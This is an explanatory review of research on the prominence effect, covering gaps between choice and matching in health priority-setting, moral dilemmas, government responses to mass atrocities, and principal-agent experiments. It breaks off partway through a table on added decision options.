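A cost-effectiveness ranking orders treatments by how much health they produce per dollar, so a cheap treatment with a modest benefit can rank above an expensive one with a large benefit. Someone who accepts this principle may still want to swap the two treatments when they see them side by side, because health benefit is a more prominent attribute than cost.

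Baron and Ubel (2001) studied such reversals in *Revising a Priority List Based on Cost-Effectiveness*. According to Persson and colleagues, the paper's findings support the prominence effect as a reason people want to revise existing lists. Baron and Ubel also considered another explanation, which their subtitle calls "distorted utility judgments", or errors in judging how much good a treatment does.

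Recent evidence on officials is less direct. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 American local government employees pairs of programmes for housing, criminal justice or employee wellbeing, and asked which, if any, they would recommend. Participants were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect, but only 5.7 points more likely to recommend a low-cost programme than a high-cost one. They also judged programmes with large effects to be more soundly evaluated, even when nothing else about the programmes differed.

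Cost clearly influenced these officials less than results did, but that could reflect their considered view that cost matters less. The two figures also depend on how far apart the researchers set "large" and "no" effect, and "low" and "high" cost. Spohn and colleagues did not include a matching task either, so their data can't show a prominence effect.

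## Which attribute will be the prominent one?

When the safer of two treatments costs more, most people would guess that safety is the prominent attribute. It is harder to guess when both attributes concern the patients, for example when the treatment that saves more lives also leaves people in more pain. If researchers had one group choose and another group match, and defined the prominent attribute as the one that counted for more in choice than in matching, the prominence effect could not explain why that attribute counted for more.

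The theory predicts the direction of a gap between choice and matching only if researchers identify the prominent attribute without looking at the choices. Otherwise, no gap could count against the theory. If people favoured pain relief more when choosing than when matching, researchers could conclude that pain relief was prominent, and they could conclude the same about survival if the gap went the other way.

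### What could make an attribute prominent

Slovic asked people which attribute matters more, and Evangelidis defines prominence as relative importance. But the answer depends on what people think they are comparing. Slovic asked the Oregon students how important home runs and batting average were "generally speaking", when judging a large number of players, rather than how much the difference between two particular players mattered. Someone can consider survival more important than comfort in general and still think that one extra survivor in a hundred matters less than sparing all hundred severe pain. In the cigarette experiment, Slovic assumed that people would value money more than cigarettes costing the same amount. Using equal dollar amounts makes the comparison definite, but most attributes have no market price.

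Other researchers use different criteria. Persson and colleagues name both defensibility and salience as possible reasons for prominence, and think that emotion probably makes a choice easier to defend. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2022) explain salience by contrast and surprise, which can draw attention to a feature whether or not people consider it important. Willemsen and Keren (2002), in *Negative-based prominence*, found that people are especially sensitive to negative features when they choose.

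An attribute's format may also affect whether it is the prominent one. In early research on choice and matching, the prominent attribute was often qualitative, such as a brand, while the other was a number, such as a price.

These criteria often agree, but not always:

| Criterion | Batting average or home runs | Fewer deaths or lower cost | Survival or relief from a symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | Batting average | Fewer deaths | Probably survival |
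| Defensibility | Batting average | Fewer deaths | Probably survival |
| Salience, judged by contrast | Depends on the players | Lower cost | Relief |
| Emotional force | Neither | Fewer deaths | Unclear |
| Words instead of numbers | Neither | Neither | Relief |

Only the entry on the importance of batting average is based on a measurement, and the rest are plausible guesses. In the traffic problem, cost has the greater contrast because $55 million is more than four times $12 million, while 570 deaths are only 14% more than 500. Deaths still gained weight in choice, so contrast alone is a poor guide to prominence in this problem.

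### Survival against suffering

The last column of the table describes the experiments in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*. Benjamin Lemli and Justin Landy wrote nine pairs of treatment programmes for patients with a fictitious cancer. In each pair, one programme had a higher survival rate, and the other spared patients a symptom such as migraine, chronic depression or abdominal pain.

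Some participants picked the programme that was more ethical to fund. Others rated both programmes from −4 to +4, or filled in a missing survival rate to make them equally ethical to fund. In the first study, each person did only one of these tasks. In the second, students did the matching task and one of the other two, at least 13 days apart. The table shows how often people favoured the programme with the higher survival rate, leaving out ties:

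| Study | Matching | Choice | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants, separate groups | 85% | 57% | 62% |
| Students, same people twice | 59% | 46% | 42% |

Choices and ratings did not differ significantly in either study. The combined figures were 60% in the first study and 44% in the second, so survival counted for less in choice and rating than in matching.

This result is an ordinary prominence effect if people consider relief from symptoms more important than survival, and the opposite if they consider survival more important. Lemli and Landy did not ask people which attribute they considered more important, and accept that one could argue for either.

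The first study also has a problem with careless answers. As a warm-up, participants compared a programme that saved 78% of patients and removed a symptom with one that saved 40% and did not. Lemli and Landy excluded the 102 people who failed this check, out of 251 who completed the study. People who answer at random can pass by luck, so some of the remaining 149 were probably careless too. Only about 45 of the 149 did the matching task. (The abstract gives a total of 500 participants for all three studies, but the final samples add up to 413.) Careless answers pull the result towards 50%. Since 85% and 60% are both above half, noisier answers in choice and rating could produce this gap on their own.

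The second study, with 138 students in the final sample, is more convincing on this point. In six of the nine pairs, most matching answers favoured survival while most choices or ratings favoured relief from the symptom. On average, 29% of the students favoured survival only in matching, but 17% showed the opposite inconsistency, favouring it only in choice or rating. Reversals were far more systematic in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment with bets, where very few went against the main pattern.

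Whether people see the options together or separately also matters. In a third study, 126 people rated the programmes either side by side or one at a time. They rated the programmes with higher survival as more ethical when they saw them side by side, but rated the two kinds about equally when they saw them one at a time. A survival rate means little to most people until they can compare it with another, but they know that a migraine is bad without any comparison. It made no difference whether Lemli and Landy described the suffering as a symptom of the disease or a side effect of the treatment.

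### Killing one person to save many

The same research group found a larger gap in judgments about killing. Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2023), in *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, wrote six pairs of stories. In one story of each pair, someone kills a person directly, with heinous violence, to save 100 others. In the other, someone kills a person indirectly to save 5. Participants judged which act was more right, rated both, or filled in a number of lives that would make them equally right. The table shows how often they favoured the direct killing that saved 100:

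| Comparison | Participants | Matching | Other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching and choice, separate groups | 97 | 92% | 60% |
| Matching and rating, separate groups | 93 | 93% | 53% |
| Matching and either choice or rating, same students | 134 | 86% | 53% |

A further experiment, with 100 people, did not compare the killing with a second act. One group said whether it was right to kill a person directly to save 50 others, and approved in an average of 4.0 of the six stories. The other group stated how many lives would have to be at stake to make the killing right. Their answers implied that they would approve of killing one to save 50 in an average of 5.6 stories.

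Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, published six studies with 719 participants in all, including the comparisons with choice and rating. Hamblen, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Forbidden, Permissible, or Required?*, found reversals again when they asked 115 people how strongly they believed each killing was forbidden, permissible or required.

The way of killing counted for more in choice and rating than in matching, as one would expect if emotional force or being described in words makes an attribute prominent. If importance makes an attribute prominent, the prediction is unclear, because people disagree about whether the number of lives saved matters more than how someone saves them. The matching task also makes sense only if some number of lives would make the two killings equally right, so someone who thinks no number could has no sensible answer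 to give.

### Words, numbers and the missing number

In both the cancer and killing experiments, the attribute that counted for more in matching was the only one expressed in numbers, and it was always the one people had to fill in. The results therefore have possible explanations besides the emotional force of suffering and violence. A quantitative task may lead people to concentrate on numerical attributes, as strategy compatibility implies. Or people may give survival extra weight because their answer is itself a survival rate, as scale compatibility implies.

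Anchoring is another possibility. Suppose, with invented figures, that Programme A saves 50% of patients but leaves them with migraines, while Programme B saves 42% and prevents the migraines. A participant who thinks preventing the migraines is worth 10 percentage points of survival should prefer B.

- If A's rate is missing, they should write 52. If they stay too close to B's 42 and write 46, they seem to prefer A, which actually saves more than 46%.
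- If B's rate is missing, they should write 40. If they stay too close to A's 50 and write 46, they again seem to prefer A, because B actually saves less than 46%.

Lemli and Landy varied which programme had the missing rate, but the error favours survival either way, so varying it protected less against the error than varying the blanks did in the traffic problem.

In the first study, support for the higher survival rate was greater in matching than in choice and rating by 23 points for chronic depression and by 22 points for onycholysis, in which the nails come loose from the nail bed. Across all nine symptoms, this gap ranged only from 22 to 31 points. That fits badly with emotional force as the explanation, because worse suffering should then have produced a bigger gap. However, with about 45 matching answers per pair, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between symptoms.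 Lemli and Landy had also used a pretest to select symptoms whose relief could outweigh a higher survival rate when people rated the programmes one at a time.

In Selart's experiments, where both effectiveness and pain relief had numerical scores, effectiveness counted for more in choice and rating than in matching. When Lemli and Landy described the suffering in words, the effect was reversed. The difference in format could explain this, but effectiveness is not the same as survival, and the two sets of experiments differ in many other ways.

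A number can be the prominent attribute. In *Understanding the Preferences and Considerations of the Public Towards Risk‐Stratified Screening*, people thought aloud while they chose between screening programmes for bowel cancer. They typically looked first at the number of deaths prevented, which they called an objective measure. They felt a moral obligation to save the most lives and seldom accepted more deaths in return for something else.

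Lemli and Landy suggest describing the suffering with a number too, such as patients' own ratings of their pain out of 10. Researchers could then leave a pain rating blank for half of the matching group. If relief still gained weight in choice whichever number was missing, neither the format nor the position of the blank could explain the gain.

### Does a person's role matter?

If defensibility makes an attribute prominent, the prominent attribute could depend on the decision maker's job. For example, a finance minister may find it easier than a health minister would to defend choosing an option for its low cost.

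*Studying the prominence effect amid the COVID-19 crisis* (Maaravi and Heller, 2021) tested this in Britain in April 2020 with 420 people from an online platform. They read that a small town expected 600 deaths from COVID-19 over the next year. Programme X would reduce the number to 500 for £55 million a year, and Programme Y would reduce it to 570 for £12 million. These are the figures from the traffic problem, in pounds instead of dollars. Some participants imagined being policymakers in the treasury, others in the health ministry, and a control group had no role.

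Half of each group chose a programme. The other half judged whether £55 million was the right cost to make X as attractive as Y, and then filled in their own figure.

| Role | Chose X | Said £55 million was too high | Average cost filled in for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | 31% | 95% | £15.9 million |
| Health ministry | 41% | 97% | £16.4 million |
| None | 47% | 98% | £16.2 million |

People given the treasury role were less likely to choose X than people given no role, though the difference was only just significant. The health role did not make people more likely to choose it. In all three groups, preventing deaths still counted for more in choice than in matching, so the treasury role may have weakened the effect but did not make cost the prominent attribute. But imagining a job in a five-minute questionnaire is a weak test, and Maaravi and Heller acknowledge that people without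 experience of policymaking may not have related to the roles.

According to the abstract, health concerns were more prominent in choice unless people had the treasury role. Yet no more than half of any group chose the programme that prevented more deaths, whereas most people did in the traffic problem. Maaravi and Heller suggest that the start of the British lockdown had made financial issues more salient. If so, circumstances can change how much an attribute counts, but the study had no data from before the lockdown for comparison.

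The matching answers look too low to be a good benchmark. An average of about £16 million for X is only £4 million more than the cost of Y, which implies that preventing each of the 70 additional deaths is worth about £60,000. People may have stayed close to the £12 million cost they were shown for Y. Maaravi and Heller always left the cost of X blank, so their design could not offset any such bias.

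### The pull of zero

Reducing a risk of death from 2% to 1% saves 10 patients in 1,000, and so does reducing it from 1% to zero. But only the second reduction allows a decision maker to say that nobody will die.

In *Much Ado About Nothing*, Zhang and Slovic (2017) found strong preferences for options that offered a possibility of no deaths, even when the expected number of deaths was relatively high. They call the special attraction of these options the zero effect, and suggest prominence as one explanation, because such an option is easy to defend. If they are right, asking people how important safety is in general would not fully measure its prominence, since safety could have more influence on a choice when one of the options offers a possibility of no deaths.

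However, the effect appeared when Zhang and Slovic described the outcomes as lives lost, but not when they described them as lives saved. Defensibility alone doesn't explain this, because "everyone will be saved" is as good a defence as "nobody will die". *Explaining Risky Choices with Judgments* (2021) discusses an alternative called fuzzy-trace theory, in which people reduce options to a gist such as "some die" or "none die". On this theory, a zero matters in itself, and "everyone will be saved" doesn't contain one.

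In an experiment from *Compassion Fade*, about half of the participants chose an option with a high risk of 150 deaths, and many said the possibility of zero deaths attracted them. When the researchers added one identified victim to that option, only 34% chose it, although the expected number of deaths rose only from 75 to 75.5. But participants may have been reacting to the victim's identity, so the experiment does not cleanly test how much the possibility of zero deaths influenced their choices.

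People can also be drawn to an attribute that they would not defend on reflection. For example, saving 10 people out of 10 can seem better than saving 11 out of 100. *Proportion dominance in valuing lives* describes 2006 research by Bartels, who found this preference even when people saw the options side by side and could tell that they would save fewer lives. When Bartels later asked them how much proportions should count, they recognised that the preference was wrong.

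### Predicting prominence before anyone chooses

Importance has the best record as a predictor, because Slovic measured it separately for ten kinds of decision and most people chose accordingly. The other criteria have no comparable record, so researchers should measure them too and keep the answers apart. They could proceed as follows:

1. Settle the exact wording, numbers and layout of the options.
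2. Ask people who will do neither the choice nor the matching task to divide 100 points between the attributes by importance. Ask about the attributes in general and also about the actual differences between the options.
3. Ask another group which option would be easier to defend to a critic, and which difference between the options affects them more emotionally.
4. Check whether people trust the figures for both attributes, which Evangelidis found to matter.
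5. If one attribute is in words or one option reaches zero, prepare a second version with numbers for both attributes and no zeros.
6. Write down which attribute should gain weight in choice. If importance and defensibility point to different attributes, write down a separate prediction for each.

Different matching groups should then fill in different attributes, as in the traffic problem. With the cancer programmes, suppose most people in step 2 gave more points to survival on both questions. The prediction would then be that survival counts for more in choice than in matching, and a result like Lemli and Landy's 60% against 85% would be evidence against that prediction.

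## Does the effect explain government inaction on mass killing?

Slovic's 1975 article already applied his findings to foreign policy, with the prediction that a hesitant government would favour a defence alliance over a trade alliance. Four decades later, Slovic (2015), in *When (In)Action Speaks Louder Than Words*, used similar reasoning to explain why governments that condemn genocide rarely use force to stop it. His argument, which he has repeated in talks and with several co-authors, has five steps:

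1. Officials sincerely place a high value on the lives of foreign civilians.
2. Protecting those civilians by force would put national security at risk, for example by costing soldiers' lives or diverting troops from fighting terrorists.
3. Officials have no clear idea how much security they would give up to save a given number of foreign lives.
4. A decision in favour of security is easier to defend to the public, Congress and other countries.
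5. Officials therefore decide in favour of security, and their humanitarian values appear to collapse.

David Delaney, a former lawyer at the US Department of Homeland Security, later developed the argument with Slovic. In *Countering the Prominence Effect* (2019), they think officials are probably unaware that the effect is influencing their decisions. Leaders would find it abhorrent to decide that distant lives don't matter, but they give those lives too little attention when they concentrate on security.

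Slovic's main examples are Darfur and Syria. In a 2016 talk, *Psychological Perspectives on Terrorism, National Security, and Human rights*, he put the death toll in Darfur at up to 400,000 and quoted a State Department document that put Syria's at over 400,000. President Obama had called preventing such atrocities a "core moral responsibility" of the United States. In 2013, however, he said his "bottom line" on Syria had to be "what's in the best interest of America's security".

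Slovic also quoted a recorded conversation between Secretary of State John Kerry and Syrians opposed to their government. Kerry said the United States wanted their help against Islamic State and al-Qaeda, which had "basically declared war on us". But he said the United States would not join them in fighting Hezbollah, a Lebanese militia allied with the Syrian government, because Hezbollah "is not plotting against us".

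### A speech is not a matching answer

These quotations show that American leaders put security first, but they don't show that leaders gave it more weight in their decisions than their own values justified. An official can sincerely call preventing genocide a moral duty and still think this duty justifies only a small risk to soldiers.

To detect a prominence effect, researchers would need to know how many civilians an official thinks an intervention must save to justify a given number of soldiers' deaths. Suppose an official says that an intervention expected to result in 100 soldiers' deaths would be worthwhile if it saved at least 5,000 civilians. If the official then rejected one that would save 20,000 civilians with the same number of soldiers' deaths, the decision would contradict that answer, and prominence could explain why. Rejecting one that would save only 3,000 would be consistent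 with the answer, even if the official had said "never again" in speeches.

Slovic assumes that people have to justify their decisions but not the values they express. That is reasonable for an anonymous questionnaire, but Obama was speaking publicly at the Holocaust Memorial Museum, and he may have overstated how much he would give up to save foreign lives.

Officials may also doubt that intervention would work. Arithmetic of Compassion asks what kind of security could be worth half a million lives, but that comparison is right only if intervention would have saved them all. An intervention with a 10% chance of preventing 100,000 deaths would prevent 10,000 on average, before subtracting the soldiers and civilians it would kill. Someone who valued foreign and American lives equally might still reject that intervention.

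A further difficulty is that if officials really had no exchange rate between lives and risk, they would have no stated trade-off for their decision to contradict. People can make at least some trade-offs of this kind. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (2022) asked people how many soldiers and how many civilians it would be right to save in a series of wartime dilemmas. A single formula, with a weight for each group, fitted the average answers. The weights changed sensibly with the circumstances, so that soldiers' lives counted for less when the soldiers were willing and the civilians were not.

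Officials may find it much harder to trade lives against something as vague as national security. Gregory and Slovic point out in *Decision Making to Prevent Genocide* that decision makers may need to construct a special scale before they can measure national security.

### Is security really easier to defend?

Delaney and Slovic also apply their argument to torture. In Gallup polls they cite from 2001 and 2005, 53% and 59% of Americans were unwilling to have the government torture known terrorists who had details of future attacks. Officials authorised harsh interrogations anyway, and Delaney and Slovic think torture was the more defensible option for people responsible for preventing attacks. But if most of the public opposed torture, it can't have been easy to defend to them. Officials may have feared blame for another attack more than blame for torture, which differs slightly from the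 explanation in the fourth step.

Security doesn't always dominate public opinion either. In four surveys conducted between 2016 and 2024, Williamson (2025), in *Who Gets the Guns?*, told Americans that their government was considering military aid to a friendly country. The country was either a democracy that respected human rights or an autocracy that violated them, and it either had a threatening terrorist group or did not. In all four surveys, the type of government affected support for aid more than the terrorist threat did.

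The results were different for internationalists, who want the United States to take a leading role in the world. In three of the surveys, they gave democracy and human rights noticeably less weight when there was a terrorist threat. This is relevant to Slovic's argument because internationalists have historically dominated the American foreign policy elite. However, the shift was consistent with their stated values, which already allowed for compromise. In separate survey questions, internationalists were more likely than isolationists to say both that the United States should promote democracy and that it should work with autocratic militaries against terrorists.

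*Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to a decision about rescue. Participants imagined commanding a military camp and decided whether to let in civilians fleeing shelling. About 80% of military participants refused, while civilian participants were roughly evenly split. Participants rated concerns about care as highly as concerns about consequences and their role as commander.

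Participants rated care highly and then refused to let the civilians in. This resembles Slovic's collapse, but it could also be consistent with their values, because they thought refusing would cause less harm overall. They also considered refusing less just and less socially acceptable than letting the civilians in, so it is an odd example of choosing the most defensible option. Participants in this experiment and Williamson's were not asked to state an exchange rate, so neither experiment can show whether security gained weight in choice.

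### Other reasons for doing nothing

In *Valuing Foreign Lives in Genocides & Mass Atrocities*, the law professor Lesley Wexler (2015) replied to Slovic's article by listing other obstacles. She explains that international law generally forbids using force in another country without the approval of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto it. The council approved force in Libya, but Russia and China blocked it in Syria. States can act without approval, as they did in Kosovo, but they face serious political consequences. Within the United States, Wexler thinks politics constrains the president more than the law does. Kerry told the Syrians in the same recorded conversation that Congress would never agree to use force.

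Slovic doesn't think prominence is the only psychological cause either. Gregory and Slovic discuss psychic numbing, in which people become less sensitive to each additional death as the number grows, and a feeling of inefficacy, in which helping the people one can save seems pointless because there are others one can't. They suggest that numbing may explain why the United States attacked Syria after seeing images of children suffering from chemical weapons, but not after years of rising death tolls. Prominence alone doesn't explain this, since the images did not make American security any less important.

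Interventions that did happen are as informative as failures to intervene. The Obama administration used force to protect the Yazidis, a religious minority in Iraq, but not to protect people in Syria or the Central African Republic. The Yazidis' attackers were Islamic State, which the administration also saw as a threat to Americans, so using force served both security and rescue. That fits Slovic's argument, but it also fits an ordinary calculation in which two benefits make an intervention more attractive than one would.

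It isn't always clear which option is better for security. Delaney and Slovic accept that preventing a state from collapsing can limit terrorism, and that American officers often support foreign aid for this reason. Unless we know how officials judged the risks in each case, we can cite security to explain either intervention or inaction.

A better test would compare similar atrocities in which intervention had the same chance of success and faced the same legal obstacles, but posed different risks to security. Even that comparison would show only that security matters to officials, not that it matters more in their choices than in their stated trade-offs. The records of national security deliberations that might reveal those trade-offs are mostly classified, and Arithmetic of Compassion concedes that this makes the effect hard to assess. Slovic, Gregory and colleagues present the role of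 prominence as a hypothesis in their book chapter on the subject.

### Whose civilians count?

The public may also value some foreign lives much more than others. *How civilian casualty information shapes support for US involvement* (Kraitzman, Etienne and Albarracin, 2024; journal version 2025) examined how news of civilian casualties affects Americans' willingness to help a country at war.

In one experiment, with 1,152 people in the analysis, some participants read that Russia's invasion had killed or injured over 100,000 Ukrainian civilians. Their average support for American aid was 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale than among people who read a general article about the war. In a similar experiment with a nationally representative sample, the difference was 0.18 points. In a third, people who read about civilian casualties were 0.22 points more supportive than people who read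 about the same number of military casualties. These effects are small, but they show that information about foreign victims can increase support for involvement.

The last experiment used invented wars. In each of ten rounds, 300 Americans saw two conflicts, each between an American ally and an adversary, and chose which ally should get more military, diplomatic and economic support. The table shows how the chance of choosing an ally changed as each feature of its war went from the lowest to the highest value:

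| Feature of the war | Range | Change in the chance of choosing the ally |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian casualties in the ally | 0 to 100,000 | About 40 points higher |
| Civilian casualties in one recent attack on the ally | 0 to 200 | About 20 points higher |
| Civilian infrastructure lost by the ally | 0 to 40% | About 10 points higher |
| Civilian casualties in the adversary | 0 to 100,000 | No significant change |
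| Civilian infrastructure lost by the adversary | 0 to 40% | No significant change |
| Length of the war | 0 to 60 months | No significant change |

Kraitzman and colleagues conclude that civilian harm increases support for involvement only when the victims belong to an ally. However, participants could not help the adversary's civilians. They could only support an ally that was described as having harmed those civilians. If participants had cared about them, one would expect more casualties to make the ally less attractive. That didn't happen, which suggests that these deaths counted for little. But the researchers asked about empathy only for the allies, so we don't know whether participants felt sorry for the adversary's civilians and ignored them anyway.

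This matters for Slovic's examples because neither Sudan nor Syria was an American ally. If Americans place little value on civilians in such countries, a government that does nothing for them may accurately reflect public opinion. The experiments did not test the prominence effect, because they did not vary the risk to American security or ask what participants would sacrifice to save a given number of people.

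### Proposals for national security lawyers

Delaney and Slovic want government lawyers to draw officials' attention to humanitarian aims. Lawyers advise at every level of government, and many know the relevant treaties better than the officials they serve. American professional rules also allow them to discuss moral, economic, social and political considerations with a client. Delaney and Slovic recommend five steps:

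- Lawyers should specify whether they are advising a particular official, an agency or an institution such as the presidency.
- They should discuss humanitarian interests in a separate part of their written advice.
- Agencies should set up a panel that lawyers can consult in confidence about ethical concerns.
- Lawyers and officials should discuss the purposes of laws such as the Geneva Conventions, as well as what those laws permit and forbid.
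- Organisers should redesign meetings, for instance by having people write down their preferred option before the discussion or by displaying photographs of refugees.

They also discuss appointing an expert to argue for humanitarian values in meetings with the president, an idea from a 2017 workshop. They warn that other officials might leave all humanitarian concerns to this advocate, and that an administration might use the advocate's presence as false proof that it had taken those concerns seriously.

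Delaney and Slovic advise against simply presenting rescue as a security measure, because that reinforces attention to security. Wexler adds that soldiers sent to protect oil supplies or change a regime may take less care to protect civilians than soldiers sent to save them.

Nobody seems to have tested the five steps in government, and Delaney and Slovic acknowledge that the steps' precise benefits are unknown. Gregory and Slovic describe two workshops in which ambassadors and State Department staff used related methods, such as tables comparing the consequences of each option. Former senior officials found such tools useful when they considered a hypothetical genocide, but that doesn't show the tools would change a real decision.

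The nearest precedent for Delaney and Slovic's advocate is the Atrocities Prevention Board, a committee of officials from several agencies that Obama set up in 2012. According to Wexler, the board had no budget or dedicated personnel, although its staff met weekly and it analysed risks in countries such as Kenya, Burma and Bangladesh. It had made little progress on using early warnings to trigger policy reviews. Its record is weak evidence about the prominence effect, because Wexler could not tell whether the board had failed to persuade senior officials, had become involved too late, or had weighed the lives fully and still found intervention unwise. The advocate, unlike the board, would speak directly to the president during decisions.

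Governments have also tried public commitments, with poor results. Wexler notes that neither Obama's "red line" on chemical weapons in Syria nor the American declaration of genocide in Darfur led to a humanitarian intervention. She suggests that the board could estimate how many lives each option would save or put at risk, and perhaps give those lives a monetary value, so that officials could compare them with security costs. Masur (2015), in *The Intractable Normative Complexities of Valuing Foreign Lives*, doubts that one system of valuation could work, because military actions and regulations raise such different issues that officials may have to judge each case separately.

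Any such office also depends on continued political support. The Pentagon has a programme to reduce civilian harm from its own operations, which is a different task from stopping atrocities by others. The legal publication Lawfare reports that the Trump administration cut the programme's staff from 40 to nine by the end of the 2025 fiscal year, even though federal law requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian harm.

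## Which answer reflects people's values, and can the gap be narrowed?

A gap between choice and matching shows only that the two answers conflict. Persson and colleagues assume that the decision is the mistake when they warn that health systems neglect opportunity costs, as does Slovic when he argues that governments neglect foreign victims. Suppose the invented participant in the traffic problem, who thinks Programme X would have to cost $26 million to be as attractive as Programme Y, then chooses X at $55 million. The matching answer values preventing a death at $200,000, while the choice values it at $614,000 or more. Either or both could be wrong, and the person may not have a fixed value for preventing a death.

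### Three ways to read the gap

The case against choice is that it gives the prominent attribute too much weight, because people can choose without working out a trade-off. Someone who picks X because lives matter more than money could give the same reason if X cost $500 million, or if it prevented 7 more deaths than Y instead of 70. Matching at least makes people think about the amounts.

The case against matching is that it gives the prominent attribute too little weight, and a calculation by Maaravi and Heller supports this. In their version of the traffic problem, Programme Y prevents 30 deaths for £12 million, or £400,000 each. At the same cost per death prevented, Programme X, which prevents 100, would cost £40 million. Anyone who thinks Y is worth its price and values each life equally should fill in at least £40 million for X. The average answer was about £16 million. Participants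 weren't asked whether Y was worth its price, and some may have thought it wasn't, but it would be surprising if most thought so. Their matching answers therefore probably undervalued the additional lives.

Another possibility is that people have no settled preference to reveal. Cailloux and Destercke say that a person prefers one option to another if they feel drawn to it when they see both, and if the attraction lasts a reasonable time and survives irrelevant changes in context. By this definition, someone whose answer depends on the task has no preference between the two options. Their preferences are incomplete, which is different from being indifferent. If one option became slightly better, an indifferent person would take it, but someone with incomplete preferences might still be torn.

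One objection is that people could have complete preferences and simply make errors. Cailloux and Destercke reply that the answers change systematically. They cite the polluted beach problem, in which 48% of 104 people chose the complete clean-up but only 12% of 170 matching answers favoured it. This is weaker evidence for their reply than the traffic problem, because both shares are below half and O'Donoghue and colleagues showed that random error alone can produce such a gap.

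Another objection is that "preference" should mean what people choose. Some researchers restrict the word this way, which removes the conflict with matching by definition. Cailloux and Destercke accept this definition for some purposes, such as keeping the mathematics simple, but doubt that it suits advice or recommender systems, where it may lead to behaviour the user doesn't want.

Incomplete preferences can still rule out some options. Methods that Cailloux and Destercke call robust consider every set of preferences that fits what a person has said, and recommend an option only if it is best under all of them. Suppose the participant in the traffic problem accepts any value between $200,000 and $614,000 per death prevented. A programme that prevents 70 more deaths than another for an extra $10 million costs about $143,000 per additional death prevented, so it is the better choice at every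 value in the range. If it costs an extra $30 million, or about $429,000 per additional death prevented, the method makes no recommendation.

Researchers can also test directly for incomplete preferences by letting people say they can't compare two options or by seeing whether they would pay a small amount to postpone the decision. If incomplete preferences cause the prominence effect, people who would pay to postpone should be especially likely to give conflicting answers in choice and matching.

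### What people did when they saw the conflict

In a seminar described in their 1988 paper, Tversky and colleagues examined how people resolve the conflict between their choices and their matching answers. Of 32 participants, 21 gave inconsistent answers in the direction that prominence predicts. Those who revised their matching answers moved them towards their choices, while a few people changed their choices.

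This suggests that people trust their choices more, but it doesn't settle which answer is right. A matching answer is easier to revise, because a person can adjust it slightly, while changing a choice means switching to the other option. If people choose the safer programme because it is easy to defend, they will probably keep defending it for the same reason when someone points out an inconsistency. People can also feel more confident in an answer without being more accurate. To test accuracy, researchers need a problem with a right answer.

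### Choosing for someone else

Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002), in *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, created such a problem by giving people someone else's values to apply. In the first study, 80 MBA students imagined working for a company that selects and markets skiing holidays. Bars on the screen showed how much the company valued each improvement. The students received $10, plus around $5 that depended on how closely their answers matched those values. In one version, the company's values were:

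| Attribute | From worst to best | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $900 to $300 | 36% |
| Slope quality | 70 to 90 | 28% |
| Chance of excellent snow | 50% to 90% | 16% |
| Travel time | 6 hours to 2 hours | 11% |
| Night life | Poor to good | 9% |

Other versions made slope quality the most important attribute or replaced cost with waiting time at the ski lift, but this made little difference to the results.

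The students first practised on pairs of holidays that differed in two attributes, and the computer corrected their mistakes. For example, they had to say what a holiday with a 90% chance of excellent snow should cost to be as good as a $300 holiday with a 50% chance. The improvement in snow counted 16/36 as much as a $600 difference in cost, so it was worth about $267, and the right answer was about $570. The students saw only bars, without numbers or a ruler, so they had to judge this by eye.

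Each student then rated 18 holidays one at a time, chose from 18 sets of three, and matched 18 pairs by filling in a missing number, always for the most important attribute. The bars stayed on the screen throughout. A second study, with 60 other MBA students, used more complicated values, in which going from the worst level to the middle one could be worth more or less than going from the middle to the best.

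The table shows how far the students' answers departed from the company's values. Its last two rows show how much extra weight they gave to the difference between the worst level of an attribute and the middle one:

| Error | Choice | Rating | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the most important attribute, first study | −7% | −9% | +46% |
| Weight of the most important attribute, second study | −9% | −21% | +23% |
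| Weight of avoiding the worst level, first study | +39% | +18% | +6% |
| Weight of avoiding the worst level, second study | +30% | +21% | −5% |

If anything, choosers gave the most important attribute slightly too little weight, although the shortfall was not statistically significant. This surprised the researchers, who had expected a prominence effect in choice. Fischer had helped to establish the effect in two earlier papers.

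Matching gave the most important attribute far too much weight. In the snow example, someone who gave cost 46% too much weight, and kept the other attributes in proportion, would write about $435 instead of $567. Huber and colleagues think this error comes from scale compatibility, and that people start from equal costs and adjust too little. Matching reproduced the company's weights very well, except for the attribute that people filled in.

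This error may be why Maaravi and Heller's participants, who filled in a cost, seem to have undervalued lives. But it can explain only part of the gap between choice and matching, because some people in the traffic problem filled in a number of deaths, and for them the error should have led to overvaluing lives.

Choice had other faults. In the first study, the step from the worst level to the middle one should have had half of each attribute's weight, but choosers gave it about 70%. They may have rejected holidays with any very bad feature before comparing the rest. Choosers also weighted the three most important attributes too equally. Yet they were more confident in their choices than in their matching answers (63 versus 43 on a 100-point scale in the first study), so confidence is a poor reason to side with choice after the 1988 seminar.

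Huber and colleagues give three reasons why they may have found no prominence effect in choice. The holidays in their studies had five attributes, while most earlier experiments used two. The students applied known values instead of forming their own. The bars may also have encouraged them to consider several attributes in turn. The studies changed all of these at once, so they can't show which one mattered.

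Even so, the results show that people can apply a trade-off when choosing if someone has already worked it out for them. That fits the view that people usually neglect the secondary attribute because choice lets them avoid working out a trade-off. The results can't show whether someone's own choice or matching answer is right, because nobody has a chart of that person's values.

### Adding options to the choice

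Extra options can change how much the prominent attribute counts. Evangelidis starts from a three-step account of choice that Tversky and colleagues proposed. People first check whether one option dominates another. If none does, they look for an option with a decisive advantage, such as a television with twice the picture quality for 5% more money. They choose by the most important attribute only if neither step settles the choice.

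Evangelidis and Jonathan Levav predicted that people who notice dominance will go on thinking in those terms, even about two options that don't dominate each other. In one experiment, a television with better picture quality cost $600 and a worse one cost $450. Some participants also saw a television with the better picture at the lower price, and another with the worse picture at the higher price. Neither addition gives anyone a reason to change their mind about the original pair, but the ratings changed:

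| Decision | Prominent attribute | Extra options | Favoured the option better on it, original pair only | Favoured it, extra options present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
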